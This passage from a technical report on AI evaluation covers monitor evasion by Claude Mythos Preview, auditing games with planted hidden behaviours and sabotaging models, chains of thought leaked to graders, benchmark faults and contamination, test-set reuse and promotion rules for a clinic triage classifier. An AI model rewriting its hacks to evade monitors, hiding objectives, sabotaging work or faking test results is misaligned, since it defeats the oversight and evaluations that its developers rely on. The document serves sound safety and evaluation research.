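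Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught to make them harder to detect. A single rewrite lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but every hack still raised a severe alert. When the model had up to ten rounds and could read the monitor's reasoning between them, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold. Anthropic considers this second condition unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. Still, the 90% figure applies to hacks that nobody has tuned to evade the monitor.

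### Planting hidden behaviour in a model

Developers of large language models also audit a finished model for unwanted tendencies, and the audit can fail. Researchers test the audit by training a model to have a particular problem and asking auditors who don't know what the problem is to find it. They call this an auditing game.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues introduced the method in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave a model a hidden objective related to reward hacking, then trained it further to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. That is encouraging, but if the teams were independent trials of one method, three successes in four would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 25%.

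More trials with people are hard to arrange because nobody can play the same game twice without knowing the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a follow-up that replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start each game with no memory of the last. A single agent solved the original game 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and it often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so the figures may overstate their ability. Another agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model, uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review its many transcripts.

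Sheshadri and colleagues extended the method to 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and writing programs that only pretend to pass their tests. For each behaviour they trained four versions, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if another model judged any of the guesses correct. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model with each set of tools.

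With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a helper model to write many varied openings for texts, which the target model continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the target model's internal activity generally did worse than the best conversational ones. One of them, which pushed the model's internal state towards honesty, lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the model then reported faults it didn't have.

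The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it, and in 22.2% on the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On the hardest type, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who had tested an audit only on the easy type would have far too much confidence in it. All the main results come from one base model, and Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that behaviour planted by such narrow training is easier to find than behaviour that develops on its own.

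The investigator sometimes failed even when it had useful evidence. One tool showed that a model's internal activity involved the format of competitive programming problems, a strong clue that the model was faking test results, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Evidence also got lost in a test of Anthropic's pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, without training them to hide it. They mixed these with two benign models and ran a light version of the normal audit, in which an automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor correctly identified all five models within a two-hour limit. But the agent's overall summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.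 Summaries of individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly, but the evidence disappeared in averages over thousands of conversations, many of which showed minor misbehaviour. The auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

By April 2026 Anthropic had run four major exercises of this kind on its audit. In the latest, the audit missed a model that introduced bugs into code only after it had worked in several sessions with the same external memory file, a situation the audit never created. Anthropic's monitoring of models in use did detect the behaviour, and its training monitor flagged the data from which the model had learned it.

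Real models have also exposed gaps in auditing. In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says it found misalignment more severe than its pre-release auditing had indicated. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

### Chains of thought that reached the graders

In 2026 it emerged that Anthropic and OpenAI had both made the simpler mistake of giving some of their graders text they meant to withhold.

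OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that monitoring a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone, since a model that plans to cheat may write the plan down. This benefit could disappear if a grader also reads the reasoning, because giving low scores to openly stated plans makes such statements rarer, but the model may go on cheating without mentioning it.

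Both companies therefore try to keep the chain of thought away from graders. In terms of the earlier formula, the output $y$ consists of a chain of thought $c$ and an answer $a$, and the reward should depend only on the prompt and the answer:

$$r(x, c, a) = r(x, c', a)$$

for any other chain of thought $c'$. Training still changes the reasoning under this rule, because reasoning that leads to better answers becomes more common. It just doesn't reward reasoning for looking good.

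In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) amended the system card (the report that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued not to train on the chain of thought. Four months later, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the chains of thought to reward code in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes (attempts at a task). The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases, the reward code included preference models, which score answers by how much people would like them. The same error had affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

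Anthropic doesn't know how the error affected the models, but considers it plausible that it changed their ability to reason without showing it or to keep secrets. One of its tests asks a model to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. When writing long chains of thought, earlier models almost never succeeded, while Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of cases. Many other things also changed between the models, so the increase can't be attributed to the error without a comparison run that lacks it.

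*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes a similar but separate earlier error that affected less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. It adds that graders had also seen the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to prevent this. Redwood accepts that Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning in its case that Mythos Preview was safe, but argues that a company that can't reliably carry out its own training plan can't fully trust its safety evaluations either.

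The same article praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built a system that automatically detects training on chains of thought, scanned its past training runs and found that it had made the same mistake. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which the faulty grader had scored 1.5% of the episodes, and GPT-5.4 Instant. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* responds to OpenAI's account of the case.

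To check for damage, OpenAI compared the scores that graders gave with and without access to the reasoning, and found no easily measurable difference. It also tracked a measure of how well a monitor can read the model's intentions, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and got the same result, but didn't repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely, and Redwood mostly agrees, although the evidence can't exclude small or rare effects.

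The April figures may not be Anthropic's final ones. In a section heading of *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, thezvi writes that chains of thought were exposed to grading pressure "Quite a Lot".

### How many samples would have found it

Redwood Research suggests that reading 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward function would probably have exposed the 8% fault, provided the reader knew that the chain of thought shouldn't be there. If a share $f$ of episodes has the fault, the chance that $n$ random samples include at least one of them is

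$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

| Share of episodes with the fault | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | above 99.9% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error) | 1% | about 30,000 |

30,000 grader inputs are too many for people to read carefully. Software can search them, and sampling by environment reduces the number to check. A fault of this kind is usually in one environment's code, so it tends to affect most of that environment's episodes and no others. Suppose a developer has 500 environments, and the faulty one supplies 0.01% of all episodes. A random sample of 2,500 episodes has only a 22% chance of including any from that environment, whereas taking five episodes from each environment, which also makes 2,500, is certain to include some. Even if the fault appeared in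 only half of that environment's episodes, five samples would miss it about 3% of the time.

Before training starts, there are no real episodes to sample at random, but the developer can sample by environment by running each one a few times. This requires a complete list of environments and can miss a fault that appears only late in training. The earlier Opus 4.6 error was concentrated near the end of training, so a careful developer would also sample separately from each stage.

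Redwood also proposes a test that needs no human reader. Software takes a random episode, alters only the chain of thought and recomputes the reward. The reward should stay the same, which makes this a metamorphic test of the equation above. Some graders score the same answer slightly differently each time, so the software should first score the unaltered episode several times and then look for changes larger than that variation.

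A harmless paraphrase of the reasoning may not reveal that a grader receives it, because the score might change only when the reasoning admits to cheating. Engineers can test for this by inserting a sentence such as "I will fake the test results". They can also insert a random string and search for it in everything the grader receives, which detects the exposure even if the score doesn't change.

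Redwood estimates that a process for catching faulty environments fairly reliably before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up, though it calls its thoughts on Anthropic's internal workings wild speculation. The proposed test covers only rewards. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview learned to imitate transcripts from earlier models, and that filters with access to the chain of thought had selected some of them. Those filters can select for tidy-looking reasoning without changing any reward, so engineers would have to run the same test on the filters' decisions.

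## Building a fixed gold-standard benchmark and keeping it valid

The clinic judges every candidate by its answers to the same 2,000 gold messages. If those messages don't resemble the ones patients send, or if their labels are wrong, even a pipeline with no other faults will release bad classifiers with good scores. A gold set also gets worse with age and use, so the clinic should plan its replacement from the start.

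### Collecting and labelling the messages

The engineers should draw gold messages at random from everything that arrives through the form, before the classifier sorts it. Messages that nurses treated as urgent would be easier to collect, but they would include too few of the urgent messages that classifiers miss, because many of them reached a nurse quickly after an earlier classifier flagged them. The draw should span a whole year, because illnesses vary by season. It should include at most one message per patient, because ten messages from one person about the same rash are much less informative than ten from different people.

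Random sampling yields little data on small groups. If 2% of the clinic's messages are in Portuguese and a fifth of those are urgent, a week's 1,000 messages include about four urgent ones in Portuguese. The clinic would need about 140 to measure performance on that group to within 5 percentage points, which means labelling every Portuguese message for 35 weeks. It can add these extra messages to the gold set if it weights the overall score so that Portuguese still counts for 2%.

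Two clinicians then label each message independently, using a written definition such as "needs contact from a clinician today". They shouldn't see each other's labels or the classifier's verdict, because a verdict on the screen tends to influence the reader. (Labels from a language model related to the classifier raise a similar problem.) Suppose they agree on 1,880 of the 2,000 messages, or 94%. If each marks 20% as urgent, they would agree on $0.2^2 + 0.8^2 = 68\%$ by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is

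$$\kappa = \frac{0.94 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.81.$$

A senior clinician settles the 120 disagreements and records the reasons. If the same argument keeps coming up, the definition is probably unclear, and the clinicians should rewrite it and label the affected messages again. Dropping the disputed messages would be quicker, but it would remove many of the hard cases and raise every classifier's score.

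Even a few wrong labels can greatly distort the score on the smaller class. If 3% of the gold labels are wrong at random, 12 of the 400 urgent messages are labelled "not urgent" and 48 of the other 1,600 are labelled "urgent". A perfect classifier would then flag only 388 of the 436 messages labelled urgent, or 89%, and fail the clinic's 90% minimum.

Somebody outside the team that trains the classifier should hold the finished set. Engineers submit a candidate to a scoring program, which logs each use and returns only the result. Each version of the set gets a number, a hash and a list of changes. If clinicians correct some labels, they issue a new version and rescore the incumbent and the January classifier on it, because scores from different versions aren't comparable. They shouldn't look for errors only among the messages that a favoured candidate got wrong, because every correction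 there would raise its score, while labels that were wrong in its favour would remain.

### How precise a score is

A score on a sample differs from the classifier's true accuracy by chance. The standard error, which is the typical size of that difference, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the share of correct answers and $n$ the number of items. For 90% on 2,000 messages it is 0.67 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or 1.3 points.

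| Group | Items | Score | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gold messages | 2,000 | 90% | ±1.3 |
| Urgent messages | 400 | 93% | ±2.5 |
| A subgroup of 100 | 100 | 90% | ±5.9 |
| Portuguese messages | 40 | 90% | ±9.3 |

The incumbent's 93% on urgent messages is therefore only just distinguishable from the 90% minimum. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. The standard error formula is also unreliable for very small groups. If a classifier flags all 8 urgent messages in Portuguese, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a classifier that flags only 69% of such messages would flag all 8 about 5% of the time.

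These margins account only for random sampling error, not for wrong labels or faulty scoring. Researchers who audited some widely used benchmarks in 2026 found that both problems were common.

### Audits of published benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports. A model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. Three experts reviewed each task before OpenAI published the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of the tasks and recommends a newer set, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro as well and withdraws the recommendation.

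Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, had a similar experience with its collection of very hard mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a corrected version from June 2026. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) examined eight security benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total.

| Benchmark | How reviewers checked it | Share with faults |
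|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model often failed. | 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software screened 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents and a researcher then reviewed those, and so, separately, did five engineers per task. | 27.4% of the 731 (agents and researcher); 34.1% (engineers) |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI ran an AI-assisted review, followed by human review. | 42% of 350 problems |
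| Eight cybersecurity benchmarks | An automated checker with web search examined 998 questions on which the models' majority answer differed from the official one. | 23.8% of the 998 |

Two of these percentages are easy to misread. The 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model often failed, where faults are likely to be concentrated. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the full set. The 23.8% is the share of suspicious answers that were wrong, and Berriche and colleagues say it isn't an error rate for the benchmarks.

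The most common fault in SWE-bench Verified was tests that reject correct solutions. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. Reviewing only failed tasks is a good way to find such tests, but it tends to miss tests that accept wrong solutions. The SWE-bench Pro audit began with every public task and found some of these. Engineers marked 9.4% of tasks as having tests that check too little, while the agents' review marked 4.1%.

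By the time of that audit, the best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even on the lower estimate of faults, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so at least 7.7 points of the top score must have come from tasks that OpenAI considers broken. A model can pass such a task because the tests are too lenient, because it guesses an unstated requirement, or because it has seen the answer.

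FrontierMath suggests that expert review can miss many errors in a benchmark. Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) that mathematicians had reviewed every problem and that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20. In a May 2026 notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, it estimated from an AI-assisted review that about a third of the problems had fatal errors. The corrected version a month later fixed 135 problems and removed 12. The collection had grown since 2024, so the two error rates don't cover exactly the same problems. A reviewer who reads a proposed solution can easily repeat its author's mistake, so the clinic's second clinician shouldn't see the first one's label.

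### Scores that depend on the scoring code

A benchmark with correct answers can still produce a wrong score. Berriche and colleagues ran ten models through the eight security benchmarks and found 15 kinds of fault, from the questions to the final averaging. Changing a single setting sometimes moved a model's score by more than 80 points.

One benchmark limited each answer to five tokens. The service that hosted GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so it rejected every request, and the scoring code searched the error messages for answers. A few letters happened to match the correct answers, so the model scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

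Another benchmark left unreadable answers out of the total, much as the clinic's tests of its own evaluation code left out timeouts. Google's Gemma-4 gave 1,000 answers, but the code could read only two. Both were correct, so the model scored 100%. Counting all 1,000 answers gives 0.2%. Neither score measures the model's knowledge of security well, and it scored 70.9% after the researchers standardised the scoring.

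These faults also affect rankings. With the settings standardised as far as each benchmark allowed, nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Berriche and colleagues don't claim that their settings are the only correct ones, and some choices, such as partial credit, are a matter of judgement. They advise publishing the whole scoring procedure as code and keeping the models' raw answers. The clinic should version the scoring code along with the gold set. If it later finds a bug, it can rescore the stored answers of old classifiers without running them again.

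### Test items that leak into training

OpenAI also found that models had seen parts of SWE-bench Verified in training. It had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task over 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out what they remembered. In some cases, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the task. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task didn't clearly specify, and the model's chain of thought showed it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Leaks and broken tests make each other worse, because a remembered answer helps most when the task doesn't contain enough information to solve it.

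Answers can also leak during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the model-ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes.

Keeping a test private helps, but people still need to know who has access. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems and had all of their statements and 250 of their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 50 solutions for checking. If a model scored much higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the other 50, that would suggest that access had helped. With only 50 problems, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the comparison would reveal only a large effect.

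Gold messages could leak into training in two less obvious ways. If the clinic sends them to the outside supplier of its language model, the supplier might train a later version on them, and that version might then label the clinic's training data. An engineer might also read the 28 urgent gold messages that the incumbent missed and write training examples like them. The duplicate check would find nothing because no message was copied, but the score would probably rise by more than the classifier's performance on new messages.

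OpenAI recommends protecting published test sets with passwords and canary strings. A canary string is a unique piece of random text placed in every file of a test set so that developers can find those files in their training data and remove them. It fails if somebody copies the questions without the string, or if a developer never searches for it.

### How repeated use wears out a test set

Engineers can overfit to a test set without seeing any of it, because each score carries some information about the items. Suppose the clinic produces 52 candidates in a year, all with a true accuracy of 90%. Their scores on the gold set will vary with a standard error of 0.67 points. The highest of 52 independent draws from a normal distribution is about 2.26 standard errors above the average, so the best candidate will score about 91.5%, which is 1.5 points above its true accuracy purely by chance.

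Weekly classifiers train on nearly the same data and misclassify many of the same messages, so their errors aren't independent. If their scores had a correlation of 0.75, the apparent gain would be half as large. A rule that replaces the incumbent whenever a weekly candidate scores higher has the same effect as choosing the best of 52 candidates at once.

The problem is larger for urgent messages because there are only 400 of them. If 52 candidates all had a true flag rate of 88% and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would score nearly 92% on average and appear to clear the 90% minimum.

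The clinic can work out how many labels would make all 52 scores reliable at once. Let $e$ be the largest overestimate it will tolerate, and $d$ the acceptable chance that any of $H$ scores exceeds the classifier's true accuracy by more than $e$. For one classifier that doesn't depend on the test set, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\Pr[\text{score} - \text{accuracy} > e] \le \exp(-2ne^2).$$

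The chance that at least one of $H$ scores is too high is at most $H$ times this. Setting $H\exp(-2ne^2) = d$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(H/d)}{2e^2}.$$

With $H = 52$, $e = 0.02$ and $d = 0.05$, the clinic needs about 8,700 labels.

This assumes that no candidate depends on earlier results. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, also cover engineers who see each pass or fail and adjust the next candidate accordingly. If the engineers follow some fixed strategy, the first result leads to one of two second candidates, the next to one of four third candidates, and so on. There are fewer than $2^H$ possible candidates in all. A test set large enough to be reliable for every one of them is reliable for whichever ones the engineers actually submit. Replacing $H$ with $2^H$ gives

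$$n = \frac{H\ln 2 + \ln(1/d)}{2e^2},$$

or about 48,800 labels for the same values. The clinic gets 1,000 messages a week, so it would have to label almost everything it receives in a year.

Its actual 2,000 labels give much weaker guarantees. Over 52 uses, the overestimate is guaranteed to stay below 4.2 points if candidates don't depend on earlier results, and below 9.9 points if they do. With a tolerance of 5 points, 2,000 labels are enough for about 1,100 uses in the first case and only 10 in the second.

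The smaller label count is roughly right for the clinic as long as the software retrains on schedule and nobody reacts to the scores. The gate's decision still determines which classifier the nurses use next week, which may affect how they label messages, but this weak influence is unlikely to make later classifiers fit the quirks of one particular gold set. If an engineer responds to a failed week by changing the settings and trying again, the larger formula applies. Both formulas describe the worst case, and the larger one assumes that engineers extract as much information as possible from every pass or fail.

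### Revealing less with each test

If labels are too expensive, the clinic can limit what each test reveals. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a reusable holdout. (A holdout set is a test set kept out of training.) The analyst can examine the training data freely, but only the software can read the holdout set. She submits a measurement, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the software, which they call Thresholdout, does the following:

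1. It computes the measurement on both sets.
2. If the two results differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training result. The analyst learns only that the holdout set roughly agrees.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Because measurements that agree cost nothing, the analyst can make a very large number of them.

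Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items. Each item had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. A simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of the strongest. Measured accuracy on the ordinary holdout set was more than 63%. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, though its accuracy estimates could be off by up to 4 points. The experiment used looser settings for Thresholdout than the mathematical proof requires, so the proof doesn't cover that result.

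The clinic would need to adapt the method. Its classifier may score close to 100% on its own training data, in which case the two results would nearly always disagree and soon use up the budget. The guarantee also holds if the first estimate doesn't come from the training set, so the clinic could compute that estimate on a second set of labelled messages.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions in which teams submit models repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds that score to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again, so the team learns nothing from small gains due to luck. For example, with a margin of 1 point and a previous best of 90%, a candidate that scores 90.6% is shown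 as 90%, and one that scores 91.2% is shown as 91%.

Blum and Hardt show what this prevents by describing an attack that needs no machine learning. The attacker submits many random lists of answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote on each item. With 500 random lists and 4,000 yes-or-no items, the vote would score about 58% on an ordinary leaderboard, although it would do no better than chance on new items. In their simulation, ordinary scores quickly became less accurate as submissions increased, while the Ladder's scores showed only a small bias.

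The theoretical guarantee is weaker for a small test set. For $k$ submissions and $n$ items, the maximum error grows like $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$. For the clinic's 52 candidates and 2,000 messages, that is about 13 points before multiplying by a constant that Blum and Hardt don't specify. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the number of items needed rises in proportion to the number of accounts one participant controls. The clinic would have the same problem if each engineer kept a separate record of best scores, so it should keep a single record for everyone. The Ladder also rewards only clear improvement, but many of the clinic's weekly candidates need only be about as good as the incumbent.

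Renggli and colleagues built their formulas into software. The user specifies a condition, how reliable the answer must be, and how many times the test set will be used. The software calculates the number of labels needed, counts each use, and raises an alarm when the set has reached its limit. Developers can then use the old set for their own experiments. Another mode needs fewer labels because it uses the smaller formula, but its alarm also goes off as soon as a model passes. This mode works for a test that models rarely pass, but the clinic expects to pass most weeks, so it would need a new gold set almost every time.

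In a competition on detecting emotions in text, checking eight successive models to within 2 points would have taken 44,268 labels with the basic formulas alone. The organisers had 5,509, which were enough because successive models gave different answers on at most 10% of the items. This low rate of disagreement makes a comparison on the same items much more precise. The software selected the second-to-last model, in line with the test results, although the developers would have preferred the last one.

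### Whether reuse does as much harm in practice

Most of these results concern the worst case, and people using test sets in practice have often done better. Blum and Hardt reran their rule on 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a competition website, and found little overfitting. The leading submissions did slightly worse on the public test items than on the private ones that decided the contest, a difference within the range of chance. Their explanation is that people who use a test set only to check whether their latest model is clearly better than their last are already following something like the Ladder.

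The best-known counter-evidence is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. They followed the original methods as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on one benchmark and 11 to 14 on the other, but models that did better on the old test set also tended to do better on the new one, and by a wider margin. Recht and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to slightly harder images, not to reuse.

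Something similar seems to have happened with FrontierMath. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts, the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. Apparently, a flawed or overused test can still identify the better model quite often, provided all models are scored the same way. This is only partly reassuring for the clinic, because its safety claim depends on an absolute level, 90% of urgent messages, and the absolute levels changed in both cases.

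The evidence may also be a poor guide to automated pipelines, because the people in these studies submitted models by hand. Software that tries thousands of settings overnight and keeps the highest score is closer to the simulated analyst who got 63% from random data. Good behaviour by engineers also doesn't help if the test items were in the training data from the start.

### Replacing the gold set

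A fixed set lets the clinic compare June's classifier with January's, but it misses later changes, such as patients starting to write their messages with chatbots. A new random sample every week would stay current and prevent overfitting through reuse, but the clinic gets only 1,000 messages a week, too few for a set of 2,000. Comparisons would also be less precise. Two classifiers that are both 90% accurate could score about 1.9 points apart by chance on separate sets of 2,000, even if the messages were equally hard.

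A reasonable compromise is to fix the set for six months and build its successor meanwhile. If two clinicians label 80 randomly chosen messages a week, they will have 2,000 after 25 weeks. The 50 unflagged messages that a clinician already rereads each week can't simply be added to the new set, because flagged messages would then be underrepresented.

Before the clinic switches, it should run the old and new sets side by side on the same classifiers. Suppose the results look like this:

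| Classifier | Old set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| January | 90% | 88% |
| Current | 92% | 88% |

The January classifier lost 2 points, so the new messages are probably somewhat harder, at least for a classifier trained on older ones. The current classifier lost 4 points, which erased its lead. Changes in what patients write would normally hurt the older classifier more, so they don't explain this well. If the two classifiers disagree on about 8% of messages, the change in their relative scores is a little more than two standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation too. The engineers should suspect that the gain on the old set came from a leak or from repeated selection. Without the January classifier, they would have seen only a fall from 92% to 88% and might have blamed harder messages for all of it.

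The clinic's 90% minimum for urgent messages should stay in place if scores fall on the new set, provided the set is a fair sample of what patients now send. In that case, a lower score means that the classifier now misses more urgent messages. An adjustment makes sense only if the clinicians deliberately included extra hard cases, and even then weighting the score is better than changing the minimum.

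For the first few weeks, candidates should have to pass both the old and new sets, in case the new one contains unnoticed labelling mistakes. The engineers can then use the old set for development. Once they have read it or trained on it, the clinic can't use it again to decide whether a new classifier is fit for release.

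## Choosing the rule for promoting a model

The clinic scores each candidate on the gold set, but it still has to decide which scores are good enough. It does this in advance by writing a promotion rule, which lists the checks, the pass mark for each one and what happens if a result is missing. The software can then apply the rule every Monday without a meeting.

### The parts of a rule

The clinic's rule might look like this:

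| Check | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Absolute floor | The candidate flags at least 371 of the 400 urgent gold messages. |
| Comparison with the incumbent | Overall accuracy is less than 1.5 points lower, with 95% confidence. |
| Comparison with the January classifier (the fixed reference) | Overall accuracy is less than 2 points lower, with 95% confidence. |
| Subgroup limit | The candidate gets at most 3 fewer of the 40 Portuguese messages right than the January classifier. |
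| Severe errors | The candidate flags all 60 messages on a list of clear emergencies, such as chest pain. |
| Missing results | Any check without a valid result counts as failed. |

The floor is 371 rather than 360 because a classifier that truly flags 90% of urgent messages would reach 360 about half the time. It would reach 371 only about 3.6% of the time, just within the 4% limit in the clinic's safety argument. But with this floor, a classifier with a true rate of 93% would pass only about 62% of the time. With 1,600 urgent messages, the clinic could set the floor at 1,462 (91.4%), and the 93% classifier would pass more than 99% of the time.

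Neither the floor nor the comparison with the incumbent is enough alone. A classifier that flagged every message would meet the floor, but its overall accuracy would be 20%, so it would fail the comparison. A candidate can pass the comparison by matching an incumbent that has become bad.

The separate limit on severe errors prevents a candidate's better handling of repeat prescriptions from offsetting a missed heart attack. Meeting that limit is weaker evidence than it seems, because a classifier that flags all 60 emergencies could still have a true miss rate of nearly 5%. The clinic would need about 300 emergency messages to show that the rate is below 1%.

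*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a similar rule for AI agents that modify their own prompts, tools or memory. A candidate must beat the incumbent by a meaningful amount on at least one main objective. It may not fall more than a set margin below a fixed reference on any protected ability. It must also pass mandatory checks, such as whether it stays within limits on which tools it may use, and no score can compensate for failing one. Lonkar has not tested the rule on a real agent.

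The number of checks affects how often bad candidates pass and how often good ones fail. If a candidate needs to succeed on only one of five objectives, and each is tested independently with a 5% false-pass rate, a candidate that is no better on any of them has about a 23% chance of passing. Lonkar therefore divides the permitted error among the tests. If a candidate must pass every check, extra checks can't let more bad candidates through, but they block more good ones. Ten independent checks that each wrongly fail 5% of good candidates would block about 40% of them.

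A rule with subgroup limits still needs an overall limit. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) points out that if a rule tolerates a small loss in each subgroup, a candidate can pass every subgroup limit and still be worse overall.

Missing results need their own rule because software can easily treat "no failure recorded" as a pass. *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) describes a release gate for language models that train on problems they write themselves. The gate counts an unmeasured check as a failure. Partly missing results caused more trouble, because the gate's paired test left out attempts in which a model had touched hidden test material. In one comparison, the base model solved 21 of 46 tasks with 9 attempts excluded, and the candidate solved 15 with 19 excluded. On the remaining tasks, the candidate looked slightly better,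 with five wins, three losses and 15 ties. Schröder then changed the rule so that a candidate must also solve at least as many of all the assigned tasks as the base model, with excluded attempts counted as unsolved.

### Setting thresholds before seeing results

Suppose the clinic had no written pass mark and this week's candidate flagged 368 urgent messages. Someone could reasonably argue for a mark of 365, since 371 is partly a judgement call. But the 3.6% figure holds only if the score doesn't influence the mark. If the engineers adjust the mark to suit the candidate, nobody knows how often the rule passes bad classifiers.

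The same goes for the choice of metric, the subgroups and the number of test items. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions an evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500. An engineer free to stop at 36 could have promoted the wrong model in good faith. Lonkar wants the developer to freeze the candidate and commit to the metrics, margins and analysis before anyone reveals the test data. If the developer changes the candidate after seeing a result, the new version needs new test data.

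A criterion set in advance can turn out to be poor. Schröder trained a small model in three rounds and tested it on 2,340 fresh programming questions. Average accuracy rose from 8.3% to 16.7%, but the registered criterion required every round to improve, and the first round added only 0.4 points. Schröder reports both the gain and the failure to meet the criterion. Most developers would probably care more about the total gain than about improvement in every round. They could reasonably write a better criterion for the next experiment, but changing this one afterwards would have made the experiment's result hard to interpret.

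### Comparing two models on the same items

The candidate and the incumbent answer the same 2,000 gold messages, so the engineers can compare them message by message. Suppose the results are:

| | Incumbent right | Incumbent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate right** | 1,770 | 50 |
| **Candidate wrong** | 30 | 150 |

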